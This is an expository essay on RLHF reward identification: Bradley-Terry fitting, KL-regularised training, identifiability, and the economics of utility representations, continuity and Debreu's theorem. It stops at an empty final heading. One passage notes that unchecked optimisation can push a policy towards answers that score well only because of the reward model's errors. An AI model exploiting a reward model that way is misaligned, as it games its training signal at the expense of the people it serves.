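# Identifying reward functions from preference data, and what continuity contributes

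## What are preferences, utilities and rewards, and what does RLHF observe?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. In its best-known use, training large language models, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A statistical procedure turns many such picks into a numerical score for answers, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Economists studied the step from choices to scores long before, when they asked which numerical functions can represent a person's ranking of options. There is always more than one such function, so people's choices determine only some features of the score. The rest depend on the assumptions and chance details of the fitting procedure.

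RLHF grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Someone has to specify that reward, and nobody knows how to do so for a task like "answer helpfully". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative feedback, such as comparisons between behaviours. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside a newer kind of training for problems whose answers can be verified, such as mathematics. Comparisons are used for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

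### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma" (*outdated*). Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source (*hedged*). The annotator preferred the second reply. We add an imaginary third reply that gives only Ramaphosa's name (*bare*), and assume the annotator ranks the three *hedged*, *bare*, *outdated*, from best to worst.

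A *preference relation* is the full set of such verdicts, covering every pair of options. We write $x \succsim y$ when the person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare it to a questionnaire with one question per pair and three permitted replies: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally desirable. The questionnaire doesn't record intensity, so an annotator who finds the hedged answer slightly better than the bare one gives the same reply as an annotator who finds it vastly better.

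Economists normally impose two conditions on the sheet. *Completeness* means that the person can compare any two options. *Transitivity* means that whoever finds hedged at least as good as bare, and bare at least as good as outdated, also finds hedged at least as good as outdated. Both conditions are idealisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in many everyday cases neither have complete preferences nor need them. Osborne and Rubinstein report about 1,300 responses to a questionnaire with 36 pairwise questions about nine holiday packages, and only 15% of the responses contained no violation of transitivity. In a quarter of the responses, the violation involved two descriptions of the same package with the features in a different order. The questionnaire was deliberately long and exhausting, and the median respondent violated transitivity in only 6 of the 84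 possible triples, so most people's answers were largely consistent. But annotators may face similar conditions, since they compare a great many answers from language models, and two such answers can easily differ in little more than the order of their contents.

A *utility function* gives each option a number so that $u(x) \ge u(y)$ exactly when $x \succsim y$. For the three answers, the numbers 3, 2, 1 work, as do 100, 2, 1 and many other triples. With finitely many options, a utility function always exists, because one can give the worst option a 1, the next worst a 2, and so on, with equal numbers for ties.

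A *reward function* gives the score that training is designed to increase. In a video game or a control problem, the designer supplies it as a fixed part of the environment. In RLHF the reward function is unknown, and a neural network called the *reward model* estimates it from people's choices. The reward $r(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ then has the same role as utility in economics. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that reducing preferences to rewards made the optimisation tractable but introduced biases nobody can fully remove.

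### From two answers to a trained model

RLHF typically starts from a language model that has already learned, by imitating good examples, to answer requests. This model (or a close relative) produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator compares them. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts. Some interfaces collect graded preferences, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce these to one bit before training, recording only which response was chosen.

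Most pairs also get only one binary label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed datasets with several verdicts per response, and found that many open datasets lack them. In the original version of one dataset it used, only a small subset of comparisons had more than one labeller. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of its 10,461 comparisons, and drew one of the four at random to simulate typical RLHF data. A single label is weak evidence of a preference. If an annotator picks the hedged response over the outdated one, she may strictly prefer it, be indifferent but required to choose, or have clicked by mistake.

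To get from bits to scores, the procedure needs an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The log-odds of the choice equal the reward gap, so two responses with equal rewards split the choices evenly, a gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the choices, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The logistic function $\sigma$ is the *link function* here, which turns a reward difference into a choice probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that this link assumes only the difference matters and larger gaps make the choice more reliable. A different S-shaped curve would turn the same rewards into different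 probabilities.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the data,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the model scores the hedged response 2 points above the outdated one and the annotator chose the hedged response, the loss is 0.13. If she had chosen the outdated one, the loss would be 2.13, and the next update would push the two scores towards each other. Annotators never give a target score for a single response.

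The last step trains the language model, which in this role bears the name *policy*. For each prompt a policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over responses; economists would call it a *lottery*. Training looks for the policy that maximises the *KL-regularised objective*

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

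Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, typically the one from the start of the recipe. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the reference model gives the hedged answer with probability 0.2 and the bare one with 0.8, and training swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is then 0.83, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.083 units of reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model. Developers want a penalty like this because the reward model is imperfect, and as Liu and colleagues explain, unchecked optimisation can drive the policy towards responses that score well only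 because of the reward model's mistakes.

The expected reward depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. With rewards 3, 2 and 1, an even gamble between the hedged and the outdated answer is worth 2, the same as the bare answer. With rewards 100, 2 and 1, the gamble is worth 50.5, although the ranking of the three answers is unchanged. Economists call information about order alone *ordinal* and information about the relative size of differences *cardinal*. The training objective requires cardinal information, which an annotator's ranking does not provide.

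### Three ways to get the reward wrong

*Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of responses and with as many annotators as we wanted, would determine the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) makes this precise by treating a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data it would generate. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The data determine the reward *up to* a class of changes if those changes lead from any reward function to all the reward functions with identical data, and to no others. Similarly, a surveyor who can measure only the differences in height between villages can determine their altitudes up to one constant added to all of them, however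 often she repeats the measurements.

Estimation error is a separate problem, and more data does fix it. If 73% of all annotators would pick hedged over bare, a sample of 100 will typically show between 69% and 77%, but a sample of one can only show 0% or 100%. With one label per pair, a reward model can only estimate sensible probabilities by pooling information from many different pairs.

The model may also be *misspecified*, meaning that annotators don't choose in the way it assumes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and reasonable annotators who disagree. Disagreement alone can produce choices that the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit. Take three equally large groups of annotators. The first ranks the answers hedged, bare, outdated. The second wants brevity above all, and ranks them bare, outdated,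 hedged. The third believes that Zuma is still in office, and ranks outdated first, then hedged (which at least tells the user to check), then bare. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the pooled annotators choose hedged over bare, bare over outdated, and outdated over hedged, each two times in three. Bradley-Terry requires a reward gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in favour of each winner, which is impossible because the three gaps around the cycle must sum to zero. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, however many labels are collected.

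In practice, estimation error, misspecification and non-identifiability occur together, and a bad score does not show which of them caused it. They need different remedies. More labels reduce estimation error, and misspecification calls for a better model of the annotators. If the reward is not identifiable, one needs a different kind of data, an additional assumption, or an argument that the ambiguity does not matter.

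### Continuity needs a distance

One candidate for an additional assumption is continuity, which comes in versions for functions and for preferences.

A function is *continuous* if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. The price of loose rice is a continuous function of its weight, but the postage on a letter isn't, because it jumps at certain weights.

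A function has a *Lipschitz bound* $L$ if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs, $|f(a) - f(b)| \le L\, d(a,b)$. If rice costs 2 euros a kilo, the total price as a function of weight has the bound $L = 2$. This condition is stricter than continuity, because the square root is continuous but has no such bound near zero, where its graph becomes arbitrarily steep.

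A *continuous preference* is one in which strict rankings stay the same under small enough changes to the options. In Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, whenever $x$ is strictly better than $y$, there is some distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that everything within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is strictly better than everything within $\varepsilon$ of $y$. Someone who wants the heavier of two bags of rice has a continuous preference, because the heavier bag stays heavier if it loses a small enough amount of rice. Their counterexample is a *lexicographic preference*, in which one attribute decides and a second counts only when the first is tied. A person with this preference over bundles of two goods prefers (1, 2) to (1, 0), but removing any amount of the first good from (1, 2), however small, reverses the ranking. An annotator who puts accuracy first and uses brevity only to break ties would behave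 in the same way, if accuracy came in degrees.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) assume continuity throughout *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* because, they argue, no finite amount of data permits meaningful inferences without it. Finitely many choices cover only finitely many options, and we can use them to infer preferences about an option nobody was shown only if similar options are ranked similarly.

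The effect of assuming continuity then depends on how we measure similarity. Osborne and Rubinstein use ordinary straight-line distance for bundles of goods, but text has no such obvious choice. If we count the words one must insert, delete or replace, the bare answer is two words from the outdated one and about thirty from the hedged one. If we compare meanings, the bare answer is close to the hedged one and far from the outdated one. With the word count, a Lipschitz bound of 0.5 would cap the reward gap between the bare and outdated answers at 1, so Bradley-Terry could never predict that people choose the correct name more than 73% of the time. With a distance based on meaning, the same bound might allow a large enough gap to fit people's choices.

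Plain continuity excludes nothing when the options are texts and distance is counted in word edits. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so a small enough neighbourhood of a text contains only that text, and every reward function and every preference on texts is therefore continuous. The assumption can exclude something only where options have others arbitrarily near them. Probability distributions over answers have such neighbours, since one can always shift the probabilities a little less. So do points in the space where a language model represents text internally. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, each of these points is a list of 4,096 numbers.

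Any reward fitted to comparisons raises three questions. Which of its features would remain undetermined even with unlimited comparisons? Do those features affect the model that training produces, or only numbers that nobody uses? Does continuity determine any of them, or is it mainly useful for drawing conclusions about answers people never saw from the answers they compared?

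## How many utility functions represent one preference, and which are continuous?

Even if one annotator compared every pair of options without error, infinitely many utility functions would fit the answers. Wakker (1991), in *Continuity of Transformations*, traces a controversy among economists in the early twentieth century to this indeterminacy. Requiring continuity seems a natural way to narrow the set, since it excludes functions that jump for no apparent reason. How much does it narrow the set?

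### Any two representations differ by a relabelling

Let $u$ be a utility function for a preference $\succsim$ on a set of options $X$. Its *range* $u(X)$ is the set of numbers it takes as values. A function $f$ on $u(X)$ is *strictly increasing* if $f(s) < f(t)$ whenever $s < t$. A function $v$ on $X$ represents the same preference exactly when there is a strictly increasing $f$ on $u(X)$ such that $v(x) = f(u(x))$ for every $x$ in $X$.

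In one half of the proof, $f$ is strictly increasing, so $f(u(x)) \ge f(u(y))$ holds exactly when $u(x) \ge u(y)$, and therefore exactly when $x \succsim y$.

For the other half, suppose that $u$ and $v$ both represent the preference. To construct $f$, take any number $t$ in the range of $u$, pick an option $x$ with $u(x) = t$, and set $f(t) = v(x)$. It doesn't matter which option we pick, because if $u(x) = u(y) = t$, the person is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, so $v(x) = v(y)$. To see that $f$ is strictly increasing, take $s < t$ with $u(y) = s$ and $u(x) = t$. The person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, so $v(x) > v(y)$, which means $f(t) > f(s)$. The definition of $f$ also gives $v(x) = f(u(x))$ for every option $x$.

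Economists express this by calling a utility function *unique up to a strictly increasing transformation*. One such transformation changes the utilities of the hedged, bare and outdated answers from 3, 2 and 1 to 100, 2 and 1.

The function linking two representations of the same preference must be strictly increasing on the range of the utility function it transforms, but it may not extend to a strictly increasing function on *all* real numbers. An exercise in *Problem Set Two*, a set of worked exercises on utility, covers this point. For example, $V(x) = x$ represents "larger is better" on the real line, and so does the function $U$ that equals $x$ up to 0 and $x + 1$ above 0. $U$ never takes a value between 0 and 1. A transformation from $U$ back to $V$ must send 0 to 0 and numbers just above 1 to numbers just above 0. An increasing function on the whole line that does this must equal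 0 everywhere from 0 to 1, so it can't be strictly increasing. In the Economics Stack Exchange thread *Debreu's ordinal representation theorem is unique up to a positive monotonic transformation*, contributors consider the uniqueness result too trivial to need a citation, though one of them shows with a similar example that it is false without the restriction to the range.

### Three ways to number "more is better"

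Imagine that the accuracy of an answer comes in degrees, from 0 to 1, and that an annotator cares about nothing else. The options are then the numbers in the interval $[0,1]$, and more is better. Here are three functions on that interval:

$$u(x) = x, \qquad c(x) = x^3, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x < \tfrac12,\\ x+1 & \text{if } x \ge \tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Each is strictly increasing, so each represents the annotator's preference. But $g$ is discontinuous at one half, because its values just below one half are close to 0.5 and its value at one half is 1.5.

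The preference is nevertheless continuous. If $x > y$, then every number within $(x-y)/3$ of $x$ is larger than every number within $(x-y)/3$ of $y$, so the strict ranking still holds after small changes to both options. A continuous preference can therefore have a discontinuous utility function. The jump in $g$ at one half comes from the choice of utility values and doesn't reflect any change in how the annotator ranks options there.

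The functions also differ in how much they increase for the same improvement. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 each time under $u$, 0.061 and then 0.091 under $c$, and 1.1 and then 0.1 under $g$. If we used $u$ as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, we would predict that people choose 0.5 over 0.4 about 52% of the time. With $g$, we would predict 75%. A ranking alone gives no reason to favour either prediction.

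### When does a relabelled utility stay continuous?

The function $g$ is continuous except at the point where its transformation jumps. This is an instance of a general result that holds under one condition on the options.

A set is *connected* if it is in one piece, meaning that we cannot divide it into two non-empty parts such that every point of either part has a small neighbourhood free of points from the other. The interval $[0,1]$ is connected, and so is the set of all lotteries over three answers, which forms a filled triangle. Connectedness is useful because of the intermediate value theorem, which says that if a continuous function on a connected set takes two values, it takes every value between them. Its range is therefore an interval.

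Suppose $X$ is connected, $u$ is a continuous utility function on $X$, and $v = f(u)$ represents the same preference. Then $v$ is continuous exactly when $f$ is continuous on the range of $u$.

If $f$ is continuous, then so is $v$, because a composition of continuous functions is continuous. Conversely, suppose that $v$ is continuous but $f$ is discontinuous at some number $t$ in the range of $u$. Since $f$ is increasing, it has a limit from each side of $t$, so it must jump there. Suppose first that the limit from below, $\ell$, is smaller than $f(t)$. Then every option with $u(x) < t$ has $v(x) \le \ell$, and every option with $u(x) \ge t$ has $v(x) \ge f(t)$. Options of both kinds exist, so the range of $v$ has a gap between $\ell$ and $f(t)$. This is impossible, because $v$ is continuous on a connected set and its range must therefore be an interval. A jump immediately above $t$ leads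 to a gap in the same way.

The range of $g$ is $[0, 0.5) \cup [1.5, 2]$, which has a gap between 0.5 and 1.5.

Wakker proves this as a lemma in a paper on the more general question of whether $f$ must be continuous whenever $u$ and $f(u)$ are. He reports that mathematicians who guess the answer at first sight will more likely than not get it wrong, and that a wrong guess is more likely the more familiar they are with elementary analysis. He also found that many textbooks on mathematical economics are not explicit about the result for utility functions.

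One of his examples shows why the argument above requires $f$ to preserve order. Take as options the points on the graph of $\sin(1/\mu)$, together with the origin. This set is connected, although the curve oscillates faster and faster as it approaches the vertical axis. Let $u$ be the horizontal coordinate of a point and $v$ its vertical coordinate. Both are continuous, and $v = \varphi(u)$, where $\varphi(\mu) = \sin(1/\mu)$ and $\varphi(0) = 0$. But $\varphi$ is not continuous at 0. It can be discontinuous without skipping a value because it goes up and down. A transformation between two utility functions for the same preference only goes up, so it would have to skip values at any discontinuity.

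Connectedness matters too. Suppose the options are the numbers in $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, and more is still better. Let $u(x) = x$, and let $v(x)$ equal $x$ on the lower piece and $x + 5$ on the upper one. The transformation from $u$ to $v$ sends 1 to 1 and 2 to 7. We can extend it to the numbers in between with a jump at 1.5, or anywhere else in the gap, and $v$ remains continuous because no options lie in the gap.

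Strictly speaking, $f$ is still continuous at every number in the range of $u$ in this example, so the characterisation holds even though the option set is in two pieces. It breaks down if we remove the single option 2, which leaves $[0,1]$ and the numbers above 2 up to 3. Let $w$ equal $x$ on the lower piece and $x - 1$ on the upper one. This closes the gap, and the range of $w$ is the whole interval $[0,2]$. To get from $w$ back to $u(x) = x$, we need a transformation that leaves numbers up to 1 alone and adds 1 to everything above. It jumps at 1, which is a value that $w$ takes, and yet $u$ is continuous on the options. Economics Stack Exchange has the same pair of functions in the opposite direction. (Texts under word-edit distance, where every function is continuous, are the extreme case.)

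### How much do continuity and smoothness remove?

On a connected set, requiring continuity removes only the representations whose transformation jumps. For "more is better" on $[0,1]$, it keeps $x^p$ for every positive power $p$, along with many other functions. Continuity doesn't reduce the cardinality of the set of representations. An increasing function can jump at no more than countably many places, so countably many real numbers are enough to specify it, and there are only as many increasing functions as real numbers. There are already that many continuous representations of the form $x^p$.

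If we assign utilities to any finite list of accuracy levels, with higher levels getting higher numbers, some continuous utility function takes exactly those values, because we can plot the points and join them with straight lines. The levels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 could have utilities 1, 2 and 100, or 1, 99 and 100. So if we know only the ranking, assuming continuity adds no constraint on the relative sizes of the utility differences among any finite set of options.

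Even a continuous function can equal $g$ everywhere outside an interval of length 0.001. One such function equals $x$ up to 0.499, rises in a straight line to 1.5 at 0.5, and equals $x+1$ from there on. Its slope on that interval is 1,001, so a Lipschitz bound of 10 would exclude it. But dividing the function by 1,001 gives another representation of the same preference, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 and the same ratios between utility differences. A Lipschitz bound restricts those ratios only if something else has already fixed the unit of utility.

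Requiring the functions to be smooth, which rules out corners, doesn't narrow the choice much. The polynomials $x + x^2$, $x + x^3$, $x + x^4$ and so on all represent "more is better" on $[0,1]$. One can also round off the corners of the straight-line construction without changing its values at the listed points.

In *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility*, Tyson considers options with two or more numerical attributes and twice-differentiable utility functions with a positive slope in every attribute. Many such functions still represent any given preference of this kind, and a strictly increasing, differentiable transformation links any two of them. Without the condition on the slope, the transformation may not be differentiable. For example, $x$ and $x^3$ are both smooth, but the transformation from $x^3$ back to $x$ is the cube root, which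 is infinitely steep at 0. The result about continuity therefore has an exact counterpart for smoothness only if we exclude functions whose slope is zero somewhere.

Tyson also notes that all these functions have the same *marginal rates of substitution*, the rates at which a person would accept more of one attribute in exchange for less of another. Suppose an annotator ranks answers by accuracy $a$ and brevity $b$, both positive, and that both $ab$ and $\log a + \log b$ represent her preference. At an answer with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, the slopes of $ab$ are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity, and the slopes of the logarithmic version are 1.25 and 2.5. The ratio of the slopes is one half for both functions, so for a small loss of accuracy she needs half as much extra brevity. Her ranking determines how she trades accuracy against brevity, but not how much better one answer is than another.

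### Choosing one function by convention

A *normalisation* is a rule for choosing one of the many utility functions that represent the same preference. Assigning 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best does not always single out one function. On $[0,1]$, for example, $x$ and $x^3$ represent the same preference and both satisfy this rule. Fixing two values is enough only when we already know the utility function up to its zero point and unit.

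A rule that selects one utility function must fix the number assigned to every level of utility. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, uses a bundle of goods as a yardstick. The utility of any other bundle is the number of copies of the yardstick (fractions allowed) that the person finds equally good. When more of every good is better and the preference is continuous, there is exactly one such number. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, proves this for a yardstick with one unit of each good and shows that the resulting utility function is continuous.

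The choice of yardstick is arbitrary, as Rockafellar acknowledges, and it can change the relative sizes of utility differences as well as the unit. Suppose a person ranks bundles of two goods by $x_1 + \sqrt{x_2}$. With $(1,1)$ as the yardstick, the bundles $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(4,4)$ have utilities 0, 1 and 4. With $(1,4)$ as the yardstick, they have utilities 0, 0.54 and 2.71. For the same preferences, the improvement from $(1,1)$ to $(4,4)$ is therefore three times the improvement from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ with the first yardstick and about four times with the second.

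A convention for choosing among equivalent utility functions keeps the reported function consistent. Without one, two analysts with the same complete data could report different functions, and a single analyst could change hers with every new batch. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) warn in *Recovering Utility* that arbitrarily chosen representations may converge to the wrong function even when the estimated preferences converge to the right one. A simple case is the sequence $x$, $x/2$, $x/3$, and so on. Every function in it represents "more is better", but the limit is zero everywhere, which would make all options equally good. Setting the utility of the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 rules this out. However, it adds no evidence about the person, and differences in the normalised utility mean no more than they did before.

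Rockafellar's proposal is more ambitious and uses *concave* utility functions, in which equal additions to a bundle never bring increasing gains. He looks for a minimally concave function for a preference, one that a concave transformation can turn into any of the preference's other concave functions. He proves that it exists on any closed and bounded region of strictly positive bundles, if the preference is smooth enough and its indifference curves are curved everywhere. It is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. He concludes that one can then essentially rely on cardinal utility.

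I think it is better to call this a well-motivated convention.

Which utility function is minimally concave depends on how we measure the options. For accuracy $x$ on $[0,1]$, it is $x$ itself, so the step from 0 to 0.5 is worth as much as the step from 0.5 to 1. If we had recorded the square of accuracy instead, the same rule would select $x^2$, and the upper step would be worth three times the lower one. Kilos of rice have a natural scale, but accuracy doesn't, and neither do the coordinates in which a language model represents text.

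There is also no obvious standard way to choose one utility function for each preference. Chambers and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Andreu Mas-Colell, who showed that on well-behaved option sets one can assign a utility function to every continuous preference so that similar preferences get similar functions. But he doubted that there is a simple "canonical" way to construct the assignment.

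### A continuous preference and a continuous utility function

Uyanik and Khan (2021) observe that the word "continuous", applied to a function or a relation, conceals many meanings. In this subject it is easy to slide between three claims:

- the preference is continuous;
- the preference has at least one continuous utility function;
- the utility function we happen to be using is continuous.

If the utility function in use is continuous, then a continuous utility function exists, and the preference is therefore continuous. Border calls this last step almost trivial. When $u(x) > u(y)$, $u$ changes by less than half of $u(x) - u(y)$ at points close enough to $x$ and $y$, so points near $x$ are still strictly preferred to points near $y$.

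Conversely, proving that a continuous preference has a continuous utility function requires assumptions about the option set, which a theorem by Gérard Debreu gives. Even when a continuous utility function exists, the one in use may still be discontinuous, as $g$ shows. A jump in a utility function therefore doesn't prove that the person's preference is discontinuous.

Sometimes, though, the discontinuity comes from the preference itself. *Problem Set Two* considers someone who ranks real numbers by rounding them down to a whole number. She strictly prefers 1 to 0.5, but she is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.999, or any other number just below 1. Her preference is discontinuous because an arbitrarily small reduction from 1 removes the strict preference. No strictly increasing transformation can make her utility function continuous, because its values are whole numbers and gaps between them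 always remain. With $g$, by contrast, subtracting 1 from the upper values closes the gap and gives back $x$. Near the jump, the annotator who cares about accuracy still strictly prefers 0.499 to 0.4, whereas the person who rounds down treats everything from 0 to just below 1 as equally good.

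## When does a continuous utility exist, and what if preferences are not continuous?

A ranking can have a utility function without being continuous. For example, the person who rounds numbers down has a discontinuous preference that a utility function can represent. Whether continuity is needed depends largely on how many options there are.

### Rankings of texts need no continuity

A set is *countable* if we can put its members in a list, possibly an endless one, so that each member has a position. The set of finite texts in a fixed alphabet is countable because we can list the one-character texts in alphabetical order, then the two-character texts, and so on, and every text eventually gets a place.

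Suppose an annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of all texts. Call the listed texts $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ and give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Then define

$$u(x) = \sum_{n\,:\,z_n \prec x} 2^{-n},$$

which is the total weight of the texts she finds strictly worse than $x$. If she is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, the same texts are worse than both, so $u(x) = u(y)$. If she strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, every text worse than $y$ is also worse than $x$. In addition, $y$ itself counts towards $u(x)$ but not towards $u(y)$, so $u(x)$ is larger.

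This argument requires neither a distance between texts nor continuity. It applies even to an annotator who puts accuracy first and uses brevity only to break ties. A reward model that scores single responses therefore needs no continuity assumption to represent someone's ranking of them.

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, study people who cannot compare some options, where each option is a record of an agent's successive states and actions. A single utility function cannot represent such preferences, because any two numbers can be compared. One can instead use several utility functions and count one option as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on all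 of them. This always works for finitely many options, but finding a representation with the fewest possible functions is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and few computer scientists expect one.

### Debreu's theorem

The formula works only if the options can be listed, and no list contains every accuracy level from 0 to 1. Debreu's theorem instead uses a list that comes arbitrarily close to every option. A subset is *dense* if every neighbourhood of every option contains a member of the subset, and a set of options is *separable* if it has a countable dense subset. The interval $[0,1]$ is separable because the rational numbers in it are countable and dense.

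In a common version of the theorem, used in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021), a complete, transitive and continuous preference on a connected and separable set has a continuous utility function. This version also requires a technical condition that holds whenever we can measure distances between options. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) derives a version that drops connectedness but requires the set to be *second countable*, which is equivalent to separable when such distances exist. According to *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018), Samuel Eilenberg's 1941 forerunner of the theorem covered connected and separable sets but allowed no ties.

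The proof for a connected set starts with a dense list $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and the same formula for $u$. As before, options the person finds equally good get the same number. The hard part is showing that $u(x) > u(y)$ when $x$ is strictly better than $y$, because $y$ may not be on the list. We need a listed option that is worse than $x$ but not worse than $y$.

When $x$ is better than $y$, the set of options worse than $x$ contains $y$, and the set of options better than $y$ contains $x$, so neither set is empty. Because the preference is continuous, each member of either set has a small neighbourhood that lies entirely in that set. Together the sets cover all the options, because an option that isn't worse than $x$ must be better than $y$. If they did not overlap, they would divide the options into two separate pieces, which is impossible on a connected set. So some option lies strictly between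 $x$ and $y$, along with a small neighbourhood of it, which must contain a listed option. That option counts towards $u(x)$ but not towards $u(y)$.

We now have a utility function, but it need not be continuous. Suppose more is better on $[0,1]$, and we list the fractions with one half first. Then $u$ jumps by 1/2 immediately above $x = 1/2$, and by less at every other fraction below 1. In the previous section, we repaired $g$ by subtracting its jump. That repair fails here because $u$ increases only by jumping, so subtracting all the jumps below each $x$ leaves zero everywhere.

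Debreu's *gap lemma* solves this problem. A *gap* in a set $S$ of real numbers is an interval, longer than a single point, that contains no member of $S$, has members of $S$ on both sides, and is as large as possible. A gap is *open* if both of its endpoints belong to $S$. The gaps between whole numbers are open, but the range of $g$ has the gap $[0.5, 1.5)$, which is not open because its lower endpoint is missing from the range. As stated in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020), the lemma is that for every set $S$ of real numbers there is a strictly increasing function on $S$ whose range has only open gaps. According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), Debreu formulated it in 1954 but did not fully prove it until 1964.

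Applying the lemma to the range of $u$ gives a new utility function with only open gaps, which don't make it discontinuous if the preference is continuous. At an open gap, some option $x$ ranks above another option $y$ with nothing between them. The options worse than $x$ and the options better than $y$ form two separate pieces, and a continuous function can jump between them. A connected set of options can't be split this way, so the new utility function has no gaps.

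For the interval we can also avoid gaps from the start. We give the worst accuracy level 0, the best 1, and the first listed level in between 1/2. We then give each later listed level the midpoint of the numbers of its nearest already-numbered neighbours. Another listed level lies between any two, so we eventually use every midpoint and the numbers leave no gap. Each unlisted level gets the limit of the numbers given to the listed levels below it. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) bases its proof on a standard textbook way of numbering countable ordered sets.

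### A ranking that no utility function represents

Now let accuracy $a$ and brevity $b$ both range from 0 to 1, so the options form a square, and suppose an annotator ranks them lexicographically, with accuracy first. The square is connected and separable, and her ranking is complete and transitive. The ranking fails only the continuity condition in Debreu's theorem, but no utility function represents it, not even a discontinuous one.

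Suppose $u$ did represent her ranking. For every accuracy level $a$ she strictly prefers $(a,1)$ to $(a,0)$, so there is an interval between $u(a,0)$ and $u(a,1)$. For two levels $a < a'$ she strictly prefers $(a',0)$ to $(a,1)$, so the interval for $a'$ lies above the interval for $a$. Every interval contains a fraction, and these fractions are all different because the intervals don't overlap. But fractions are countable and accuracy levels between 0 and 1 are not, so there aren't enough fractions, and no such $u$ exists.

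Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the square has no more points than the line. One can give each point of the square its own real number, but no such assignment preserves this order.

A preference has a utility function exactly when the options have a countable *order-dense* subset, a result that Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, describes as well known. A subset is order-dense if, whenever $x$ is strictly better than $y$, it has a member that is at least as good as $y$ and no better than $x$. In the lexicographic ranking, only answers with accuracy $a$ lie between $(a,0)$ and $(a,1)$, so an order-dense subset would need a member for every accuracy level.

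If we record accuracy in whole percentage points $k$, the function $2k + b$ represents the ranking, because one more point of accuracy adds 2 and brevity can never add more than 1. The impossibility arises only because accuracy can improve by arbitrarily small amounts.

We can also let utility be a vector instead of a single number. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that vectors of real numbers, compared in dictionary order, can represent a transitive ordering of any set of alternatives. The annotator's vector is $(a, b)$.

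### Policies make continuity matter again

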